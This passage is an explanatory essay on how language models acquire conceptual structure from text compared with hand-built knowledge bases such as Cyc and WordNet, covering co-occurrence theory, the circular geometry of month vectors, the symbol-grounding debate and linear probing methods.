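# Learned and human-defined structure in large language models, and whether more data or better data matters more

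## What learned structure and human-defined structure mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To predict well, it needs some internal organisation that links words to related words, categories to broader ones, and causes to their usual effects. Most of this is learned structure, which the model acquires from its data without anyone specifying it. The rest is human-defined structure, which people add deliberately through rules, categories, labels, and choices of data or design. Researchers disagree about whether the learned structure amounts to a grasp of concepts, how much people's corrections change it, and whether a developer does better to collect more text or to choose better text.

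For several decades people wrote the structure by hand. The largest attempt is Cyc, a knowledge base of common sense that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) listed some typical entries: nobody can eat while asleep; you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks leave such things out because readers already know them, so Lenat concluded that somebody had to type them in. By 1995 his team had written about a million entries, using a vocabulary of some 100,000 concepts.

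Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, walk through what Cyc does with its entries. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the person is smiling. The knowledge base holds the rule that people love their children, which in logical notation reads

(∀x)(∀y) (is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)

or, in words, whenever x is a person and a parent of y, x loves y. Further rules state that a daughter is a child, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of a loved one make a person happy, and that happy people smile. The program begins by assuming the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and then combines statements two at a time. The rules about daughters and about loving one's children yield the conclusion that people love their daughters; adding the scene yields the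 conclusion that this person loves this girl. After about half a dozen more steps the program reaches a contradiction, so the assumption has to go. The chain of steps is also the explanation. Every category in it (person, daughter, accomplishment) exists because somebody typed it. The rules hold only by default, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof.

Other hand-built systems were narrower. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets with pointers. The pointers record, for example, that a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant. At the time, the database held more than 166,000 word-meaning pairs and more than 116,000 pointers. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford in the early 1970s, held about 600 if-then rules. Under one rule, roughly, if bacteria from the blood are rod-shaped and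 gram-negative and the patient has serious burns, there is weak evidence (0.4 on a scale that ends at 1) that they belong to the genus *Pseudomonas*. The news outlet Transformer notes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) that this kind of program left out whatever the doctors could not put into words.

Nobody writes a pointer from maple to tree into a language model, as people did for WordNet. The model's training text contains many sentences that mention maples, shade, syrup and leaves, and a model trained on them will usually produce the correct answer when asked whether a sugar maple is a plant. It is an open question what inside the model produces that answer, whereas anyone can look up the pointer in WordNet.

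Writing structure by hand was slow. Lenat and Marcus say Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades to produce tens of millions of rules, and that larger teams mostly got less done. Lenat had expected that after the first million entries, the system would gather further knowledge by reading and by machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. In *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025, Liu counts 30 million rules and 200 million dollars in spending, and finds no evidence that the project achieved general intelligence. Liu also complains of the company's secrecy, so some of the missing evidence may be unpublished. Still, no one has shown that hand-written rules can match the breadth of a language model.

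### How developers make a language model

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each distinct token a number. Vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens are common. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights, and a model can have billions of them.

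Each layer of the model computes a representation of every token, which is a vector of numbers that encodes the token in its context. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a mechanism called attention lets the representation at one position draw on those at all earlier positions but not on later ones. The model uses the representation at the last position after the final layer to predict the next token, assigning a probability to each token in the vocabulary.

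Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t in the training text, and p is the probability that the model gave it. For example, the training text might continue "a sugar maple is a" with "tree". A model that gave "tree" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. For each parameter, the training algorithm works out which small change would have lowered the penalty. It then makes the changes and moves on to more text. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

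This procedure contains no definition of a tree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts older software, whose features programmers coded, with neural networks, whose features are patterns found during training. A model that treats maples, oaks and birches alike in the relevant respects can predict sentences about all three using less of its capacity than one that stores each sentence separately, which gives some reason to expect categories to form. But stored phrases and shallow word associations also reduce the loss. When several patterns fit the data, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favor some kinds of pattern over others. A low loss alone does not show which pattern the network has learned.

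Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all later training that shapes behaviour. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model released in late 2025, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for an intermediate stage on more selected text (midtraining and training on long documents), and 45 billion for post-training. That is about 130 tokens of pretraining for every token of post-training.

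In post-training, a model may imitate example answers, learn from judgments about which of two answers is better, or practise on tasks such as programming where software can check the result. The judgments come from other models or from labelers, people whom developers pay to write, rank or rate answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on labelers' choices scores new answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the published Olmo 3 recipe for the first two methods, with 2.1 million example answers followed by 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

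### The bitter lesson and the human knowledge loophole

The best-known explanation for the field's move from Cyc's method to this one comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that build in what researchers know. In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical models won out from the 1970s onward over systems with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors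 with neural networks.

Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge is about the long term, which people often leave out. He grants that such knowledge "always helps in the short term", but argues that the gains later plateau and the knowledge gets in the way, because computing keeps getting cheaper and the hand-built parts do not improve as a result. He therefore wants researchers to build in only the methods for finding structure. His own example from vision shows that this is a matter of degree, since he concedes that modern networks keep convolution (applying the same small detector across the whole image) and certain invariances, both chosen by people.

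Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, disputes the common view that the success of language models is the best example of the lesson. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 post for a machine-learning conference, she points out that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves a large loophole for the knowledge in the training data. A Go program can generate as many games as its developers can pay for, all equally informative, and they can choose which positions to practise. But someone has to write text, its quality depends on what the writer stood to gain, and developers have to make do with what exists. She thinks text written by other models has the same problem, because those models learned from people too. She concludes that scaling has increased the dependence on handcrafted knowledge and reduced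 researchers' control over it.

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in 2025, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, he said, "but they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models one more example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is surpassed by one that doesn't.

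Rogers's argument conflates writing the text a model learns from with deciding what text to train it on. The person who wrote an encyclopedia article on maples supplied knowledge but did not specify anything about a model, so any categories a model forms from the article are learned structure, even though a person wrote it. A developer's decision to include ten times as many encyclopedia articles is human-defined structure. Rogers's strongest evidence concerns this kind of decision. Developers now test different training data and keep whatever raises the scores on chosen benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Rogers compares this to old-fashioned AI, except that developers supply hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing hundreds of patterns. Her contrast with games is weaker for tasks where software can check the answers. Transformer reports that much of the recent progress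 in reasoning and coding comes from practice on such tasks, for which developers can generate new trials much as they do in Go. According to the same article, most of the models' knowledge still comes from human text.

Experiments can also test this disagreement. If hand-picked data are the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton had in mind, their advantage should shrink as compute grows, but if Rogers is right that better human knowledge will always be needed, the advantage should last.

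### Where people still define structure

People intervene at many points in the making of a language model, and the interventions differ in how much they settle.

| Point of intervention | What people decide | What training still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | The method for cutting up text and the size of the vocabulary | How any token relates to any other |
| Architecture | The number and width of layers, the attention mechanism, the objective | The value of every parameter |
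| Choice of data | Which sources enter the pool (the whole body of raw text) and in what proportions | Which regularities in them help prediction |
| Filters | Which documents of the pool to keep | The same, from a narrower sample |
| Labels | Which answers count as good | How to extend those verdicts to new questions |
| Written principles | Rules of conduct in ordinary prose, against which people or models judge answers | How a general sentence applies to a particular case |
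| Benchmarks | Test questions and the answers that count as correct | Nothing directly; benchmarks work by steering the other decisions |

Some of these are partly learned and partly human-defined. In the usual method of tokenisation, developers set the size of the vocabulary, and a program fills it by counting which strings of characters often occur together.

Choosing training data can come close to design. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers selected about 100 billion tokens for midtraining from a pool of 2.19 trillion. They ran many small trials to see which data sets improved which capabilities, then tested whole mixtures, including how models trained on each one performed after further training on example answers. They also removed text that overlapped with the evaluation tests. The mixture includes mathematics exercises generated by other models. The developers decided that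 Olmo 3 should get better at mathematics and chose its text accordingly, but they didn't write rules of arithmetic into it. Such a decision only changes what is common in the data, whereas an entry in Cyc fixes a category and how the program may use it.

### Four tests of conceptual structure

It is hard to settle in general terms whether a model has a concept or has only learned to produce the right words. Patel suggested to Sutton that a program could hardly imitate trillions of tokens without a world model. Sutton replied that such a program can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. The dispute is easier to settle if "world model" is defined as an internal encoding of a domain's state and rules that the model uses to predict. Researchers can then look for that encoding using four tests.

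1. It can be read out. A researcher can recover the concept from the model's representations, typically with a probe, a small predictor trained to read one property from those vectors.
2. The model uses it. When a researcher changes the representation on purpose (a causal intervention), the output changes as the concept would require.
3. It carries over. The same structure supports correct answers on tasks and in settings that the training did not cover.
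4. It agrees with an independent standard, such as the true rules of a game, a resource like WordNet, or people's judgments.

The first two tests are hardly needed for Cyc. Its rules are legible because people wrote them, and the trace of an answer lists the rules the program used. Learned structure needs a separate check for each test, since a model can pass any one of them and fail another.

Laubrock's experiments show that information can be readable inside a model even when the model's answers do not use it. He tested whether six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, could tell German texts written by people from those written by AI systems. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more artificial. A habit of answering "human" cannot explain this, because it would shift the answers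 for all texts equally and leave their order unchanged. In a second task, judging whether statements with or without a negation were true, probes scored at or near their ceiling in every model, but several models gave poor answers until post-training corrected them.

A good probe result may also depend less on the model than it seems to. In the authorship study, simple classifiers that only counted short sequences of words separated the texts well. The texts differed in their surface wording, and any reasonably complete encoding would have preserved those differences. Readability is therefore the easiest of the four to pass, and the least informative by itself.

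A model can use a learned feature that does not transfer to other kinds of text. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data and found that it became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages. On chat messages, however, its answers were reversed. A probe trained on news texts made the same reversal on the chats, which suggests that the model had come to rely on a real difference between human and AI news writing that runs the other way in casual messages. The model had learned a feature that worked on some texts, but hardly the concept of authorship. The result is also a reason not to judge the influence of human labels by their share of the training tokens.

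A model can perform well on familiar tasks even if its internal structure doesn't agree with a standard. Transformer describes a model that predicted driving directions in New York City almost flawlessly, although the internal map researchers reconstructed from it contained impossible routes. Conversely, a model's representations of maple and oak may be close together, in agreement with WordNet, without any of its answers depending on their closeness.

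A standard made by people needs some scrutiny too. Miller chose WordNet's relations because they apply widely in English and users without training in linguistics would recognise them, and he says that many other relations exist. A model that departs from WordNet may be wrong about trees, or it may have learned a relation Miller left out. A model that departs from the true rules of a game is wrong, which is one reason researchers train models in artificial worlds.

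### The three questions

With these terms in place, the disputes about language models come down to three questions:

- Do the patterns that a model finds in text amount to real conceptual structure, by the four tests above?
- What do labelers and their feedback change: the structure itself, or mainly which parts of it show up in the answers?
- When does a developer gain more from additional text than from better text?

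Data quality is how much a token of a given text improves the model on a stated measure, compared with a token of raw text. The choice of measure matters because pages that help with school mathematics may do little for dialogue. The supply of good text also matters. A developer who has little of it can repeat it for several epochs or add poorer text, and the sensible choice may change as compute grows.

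Most of the controlled evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, because a clean comparison usually requires training several models that differ in only one respect, and almost nobody can afford that at the largest scale. An effect that is clear at one billion parameters may weaken or disappear at a few hundred billion.

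## What theory says text statistics can carry

The distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954, is the classic claim that text contains structure a model could find. Harris proposed that anyone could recover some of a language's semantic structure by counting which words occur near which others, without being told what any word means. J. R. Firth gave the idea its best-known wording in 1957, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Recent work has made the hypothesis precise enough to predict the shapes that particular groups of words form inside a model.

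### From counts to vectors

Common words occur near everything, so raw counts are a poor guide. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if writers placed them independently:

PMI(i, j) = ln [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i) is the share of the text that word i makes up, and P(i, j) is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. Suppose "maple" and "syrup" each make up one word in 10,000. If they were placed independently, they would make up one nearby pair in 100 million. If they actually make up one in 10 million, the ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 10, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that occur together less often than chance have a negative PMI.

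Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns a word embedding, which gives each word the same vector in every context. As it processes text, it brings the vectors of words that occur near each other into closer alignment and pushes apart the vectors of randomly drawn pairs. These vectors can complete analogies (the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen"), although Word2vec is not trained to complete them. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that with enough dimensions, training would make the inner product of two words' vectors, a measure of their alignment, equal to the words' PMI.

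In practice, embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce the table of associations exactly. They typically have a few hundred for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, so the vectors have to compress the table. Eigenvectors are the natural way to describe this compression. An eigenvector of the table assigns one number to each word, so that multiplying the table by these numbers returns the same numbers scaled by a constant, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary. One might assign high numbers to botanical words and low numbers to legal ones. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the table.

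Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which patterns survive. They replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that they could solve exactly, and the table changed slightly as a result:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

For weak associations, M is nearly the same as PMI. Two words that occur together 1.5 times as often as chance have an M of 0.40 and a PMI of 0.41. But M always lies between −2 and 2, whereas PMI falls to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so those pairs would dominate a fit to PMI. The researchers proved that a trained embedding with d dimensions encodes the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, and that training adds them one after another, largest eigenvalue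 first. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the leading eigenvectors corresponded to recognisable topics. The proof covers only the approximation to word2vec, with a convenient weighting of word pairs, but the two behaved very similarly in experiments.

A language model has a different objective and a far more complicated network, so none of this applies to it directly. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a simplified version of next-token prediction, where concepts also appear as the principal components of the training statistics.

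### Months, years and places

The vectors for the twelve months inside a language model form a circle, with the months in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) try to explain this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume that how much more often than chance two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, so April should be associated with June as strongly as September is with November. This was close to true in English Wikipedia (2.72 billion tokens, 25,000 distinct words), where the association fell off roughly exponentially as the interval grew.

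The four seasons are a smaller example of how the assumption produces a circle. Suppose the association is 1 between a season and itself, 0.4 between neighbouring seasons and 0.1 between opposite ones.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, and that is enough to fix the eigenvectors.

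- The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. It gives every season the same number, so it does nothing to tell them apart, and centring (subtracting the average vector) removes it.
- The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have the eigenvalue 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. One contrasts spring with autumn and the other summer with winter.
- The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

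Scaling the two patterns with equal eigenvalues to unit length and multiplying them by the square root of 0.9 gives each season two coordinates: spring (0.67, 0), summer (0, 0.67), autumn (−0.67, 0) and winter (0, −0.67). These points are evenly spaced around a circle in the order of the year. If the two eigenvalues had differed, the points would lie on an ellipse instead. The remaining pattern raises spring and autumn slightly out of the plane and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. Plots of the real month vectors have the same bend.

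For any table of this wrap-around kind, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. With twelve months, one pair of waves completes one cycle a year, another pair completes two, and so on. Under the exponential fall-off, the squared size of the wave with n cycles is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets how slowly the association fades. The yearly cycle therefore dominates, and a two-dimensional plot shows the circle.

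Unlike months, which form a cycle, years form a sequence with two ends. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case. The vectors are again built from waves, but the waves no longer fit a whole number of times, and the vectors form an open, rippled curve. The curve for the years 1700 to 2020 matched the prediction except for kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years don't follow the same pattern as the others.

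The same waves explain why a probe can read out a date or a position. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a vector's components, but a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, which is the shape required to output the year. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error. Halving that bound takes twice as many components for a one-dimensional sequence such as years, and four times as many for a two-dimensional map. US states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers had to calculate the patterns for the 48 contiguous states numerically. The leading patterns vary slowly across the country, much as they would if association depended on distance alone.

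All three shapes also appear in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with two billion parameters. The theory describes simple embeddings, so this match with one small language model doesn't prove that it holds for language models in general. Even for embeddings, the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size, because real tables have many negative eigenvalues and the simple version assumes there are none. Language models can also use context, which fixed vectors cannot. The word "May" sits off the circle in an embedding because it is also a verb. In Gemma, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer.

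### Erasing the months from the table

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together, such as "from April to June". Their abstract says they removed every sentence in which two months co-occur, but the appendix describes a narrower procedure, in which they left the text unchanged and set the 144 month-by-month entries in the table to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the erased associations. Deleting the sentences would be a somewhat harsher test, since it would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words. Chiang and colleagues did delete sentences in a 2020 study of analogies, and the analogies survived.

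The explanation is that the months are not the only words tied to the calendar. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and for "beach" it is the other way round. The researchers treat the time of year, t, as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ and becomes more likely near it:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is a bump that is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is given, averaging over the year yields

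P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on g. The symmetry that the theory began by assuming now follows from the hidden variable. The explanation of the robustness follows too: the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased block has 144 entries however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, erasing the block hardly moves the leading patterns.

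The four seasons illustrate this. Suppose we set all sixteen entries in the table above to zero, then add one helper word per season (such as "snow" for winter) with the same associations that its season had. If we keep only the leading patterns, the seasons form a square again, with sides of 0.63 instead of the original 0.95. With ten helpers per season the sides are 0.87, and they approach 0.95 as more are added. Everything else that people write about winter and summer now keeps them opposite each other, even though the two words have no direct link.

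Karkada and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on Wikipedia. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. Words drawn at random gave a poorer reconstruction, and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" gave none. The researchers had picked the seasonal words partly by their association with the months, so it isn't surprising that they worked so well.

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves a similar result for topics, treated as hidden variables. If documents are mixtures of topics, then words with similar topic loadings (roughly, words that are more likely in the same topics) receive similar embeddings. Karkada and colleagues did not explain hierarchies such as maple, tree and plant. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes these to co-occurrence too.

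### The grounding objection

Many philosophers and linguists would accept all of this but deny that it has anything to do with meaning. Their argument is older than language models. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person follows rules for manipulating symbols and produces fluent answers without understanding any of them. Stevan Harnad restated the point in 1990 as the symbol-grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells his comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, and at some point a symbol has to connect to something that isn't a symbol.

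Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the argument to language models. Two people exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and one day cuts the line and answers in place of one of them. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never met a coconut and has no way to connect the word "coconut" with one. The argument has three premises:

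1. Meaning requires a connection between words and something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives nothing but linguistic form, that is, words and their arrangement.
3. No amount of pattern in the form supplies the connection.

It follows that such a model cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. Each premise has its critics, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys most of them.

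Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning always requires a connection to something outside language. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no clear referents, yet they are meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill think a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that text provides rich evidence of those roles. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference (the thing it picks out) and its sense (roughly, how it presents that thing). It reaches a related conclusion, that a model might carry something like sense even if it lacks reference.

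The calendar result gives this reply some support, since much of what "January" means is that it falls between December and February. But philosophers had inferential roles in mind. Someone who has the concept knows that if it is January, it is not July, and a month's position on a circle does not support that inference until something uses the position to draw it. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block's original version of the theory also required links to perception and action, which a text model does not straightforwardly have.

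Other philosophers accept that words must connect to the world and argue that models inherit the connection. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers through a chain of use that leads back to an original naming, so speakers can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as their source did, and it is doubtful that a model intends anything. Koch replies that a design built to reproduce patterns of use replaces the intention. Pepp would drop the requirement, since people can pass on a name by mechanical repetition. Lederman and Mahowald regard models as a cultural technology whose output takes its meaning from human writing. But models also seem able to coin names for new things,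 such as the parts of a picture they have drawn in typed characters. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this is a difficulty for all such views, because the new names have no chain of past use.

This inheritance reply may well succeed, but it would not settle whether models have conceptual structure. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a program that repeated names with no internal organisation would refer just as well as one that represents the months in a circle.

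The most relevant replies challenge the premise that patterns in text cannot connect words to what they are about. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive to people who already assume that only causal or informational contact can ground a representation. Alternatively, a representation might be about something because it shares that thing's structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence that text carries enough structure for this. Researchers can map text models' word vectors onto vision models' image vectors closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from the word alone.

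In the seasons example, the associations determine which seasons are neighbours and which are opposites, but not which point on the circle is winter. Rotating the circle by a quarter turn or reflecting it leaves every association in the table the same. Other words can help by tying one point to "snow" and "ice", but those are words too, so the problem of Harnad's dictionary remains. A mapping to images escapes these circular definitions only by using information from outside the text, which the labels supply if researchers fit the mapping on labelled pictures. The objection therefore still holds in part. Text can give a model most of the relations among the things it describes, but it is much less clear that text can connect the whole arrangement to the world.

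The premise that the model receives only form was never quite true of chatbots, which also go through post-training and in many cases now take in images. Millière and Buckner grant that next-token prediction does not look like an objective that would give internal states the function of tracking the world. They report an argument by Mollo and Millière that post-training, particularly on human preferences, can give them that function because it selects internal states for something other than continuing a text.

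### Whether an explanation by co-occurrence makes the structure less real

The calendar result can look like a debunking, because the circle of months seemed to show knowledge of the year but turns out to come from word counts. Gurnee and Tegmark drew the same contrast in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They asked whether models learn superficial statistics or grounded representations of the real world, and took their success in probing for places and dates as evidence of grounded representations.

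The contrast doesn't fit this case well. Writers live through a year in which December follows November and snow falls at a particular time. This shapes what they do and therefore what they write, which the co-occurrence counts for the months reflect. Explaining the circle by these counts alone leaves out the reason for them. Similarly, the height of a column of liquid explains a thermometer reading, but the reading is still about temperature.

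However, the counts reflect how people write about the world, which sometimes differs from how the world is. English Wikipedia associates "ski" with December, but Chile's ski season includes August. The world wars bend the curve of years, even though a year of war is no longer than any other.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well fixed word vectors predict the locations of places. He represented each of about 39,600 places by the average of the vectors for the words in its name, then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On places held out from training, the probes accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation. Some of the word associations behind these predictions are unexpected. Places farther east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", places farther west to the names of American universities,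 and places in the far south to "dengue". Because averaged names are ambiguous, Barenholtz also tried embeddings that give each Wikipedia article its own vector, and the figure rose to 79 per cent.

Most of that accuracy comes from differences between countries. A predictor given only each place's country would account for about 96 per cent of the variation. Within countries, the averaged vectors from GloVe, another embedding program, barely ordered places (a correlation of 0.06 for latitude), and the article vectors did only somewhat better (0.25). When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the predictions for it were worse than guessing the average position. The same was true of the two language models he tested.

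This is in some tension with the orderly patterns Karkada and colleagues found for US states, since those are all in one country. The most likely reason for the difference is that state names are common and appear in many kinds of text, while most of the 39,600 places are obscure. Co-occurrence statistics seem to give a decent map of well-known places, but for the rest they show little more than which country each place is in. Because successful decoding is weak evidence by itself, Barenholtz proposes tests in which a property of the world conflicts with the words associated with it, such as places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. He adds that his results don't show that language models lack world models.

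Whether the circle counts as a representation also depends on how it is used. Millière and Buckner report that philosophical theories have largely converged on two conditions, which match the tests of whether a concept can be read out and whether the model uses it. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If a frog's brain state responds to flies and occasionally to bees, calling its response to a bee a mistake requires some account of what the state is for. The months are easy to read out of an embedding, but it is harder to show that the circle is used, because an embedding does almost nothing with its vectors. In a language model, only interventions can show whether the model uses it.

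Training also loses some information that no geometry in the model's representations can restore. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that training preserves structure that recurs across many texts but not the links between a claim and the specific evidence for it. For example, a model can reliably place March next to April without any record of which sentences it learned this from.

Pairwise counts that ignore word order cannot capture some differences in meaning. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same words at the same distances, so they contribute identical counts, and no embedding computed from those counts can represent who loves whom. A language model reads tokens in order and can learn such differences, but measuring how much it relies on them requires experiments that train models on shuffled words. The theory of co-occurrence therefore gives a minimum for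 what a model can learn from text, and that minimum already includes the calendar and a rough map.

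## Reading concepts out of models trained on text

To find out what a language model represents, researchers usually begin with a linear probe. They run the model on many inputs, record its representation of each one at a chosen layer, and label each input according to whether it has some property. They then fit a formula that predicts the label from the representation:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the representation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, then sums the products and b to get a score. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the property is present. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe w geometrically as a direction in the space of representations, with the score depending on how far along that direction an input lies.

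Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with (2.0, 0.5) for maple, (1.8, 1.1) for oak, (0.4, 1.9) for hammer and (0.6, 0.2) for spoon. Training a probe for "is a plant" might give w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.8. These give scores of 0.95 for maple, 0.45 for oak, −1.35 for hammer and −0.30 for spoon, all on the correct side of zero. The probe should be judged on words it was not trained on. If birch has the representation (1.5, 0.4), it scores 0.50, which is also correct. For a quantity such as latitude, the score is the prediction, and researchers usually report R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for.

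### Two ways a good score can mislead

The probe may have learned to predict the property itself, with little help from the model. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labels on 4,000 inputs, including random ones. Testing on unseen inputs detects this memorising, but it doesn't detect when a flexible probe, such as a small neural network, computes the property from other information in the representation. If a representation contained only the digits of two numbers, a flexible probe could learn to add them and output a sum that the model never computed.

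Researchers commonly use two controls to check whether a probe's score reflects what the model learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the first in 2019, which is to also train the probe on random labels, with each word keeping the same label wherever it occurs. If the probe does nearly as well on these, its score on the real labels comes more from the probe than from the model. The second control is to probe an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. Its representations still depend on which words are in the input, and probes on such models sometimes score well.

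The property may also be readable from the surface wording, as it was in Laubrock's German texts. A control for this is to predict the property from word or letter counts, without the model.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this control into a scale. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's result is then the share of the headroom it recovers:

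U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

An R² of 0.6 gives a U of 0.83 with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7. The same R² gives a U of 0.11 with a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 1.

Garg shows why the ceiling matters, using small transformers (up to 794,000 parameters) trained on a statistical task for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. When the test data became noisier, they contained less information about the target, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which could be mistaken for a breakdown in the representation, but the probe recovered 78 per cent of the headroom before the change and 82 per cent after it.

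### Places, dates and true statements

Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* is the classic probing study of this kind. In 2023 they fitted linear probes to Llama-2, a now-outdated family of open models, and read out the coordinates of named places and the dates of historical figures and events. Garg later retested the places against a baseline based on the letter sequences in each name. The baseline scored surprisingly high, with an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States, presumably because spelling reveals a name's language and region. The probes still closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, for raw scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

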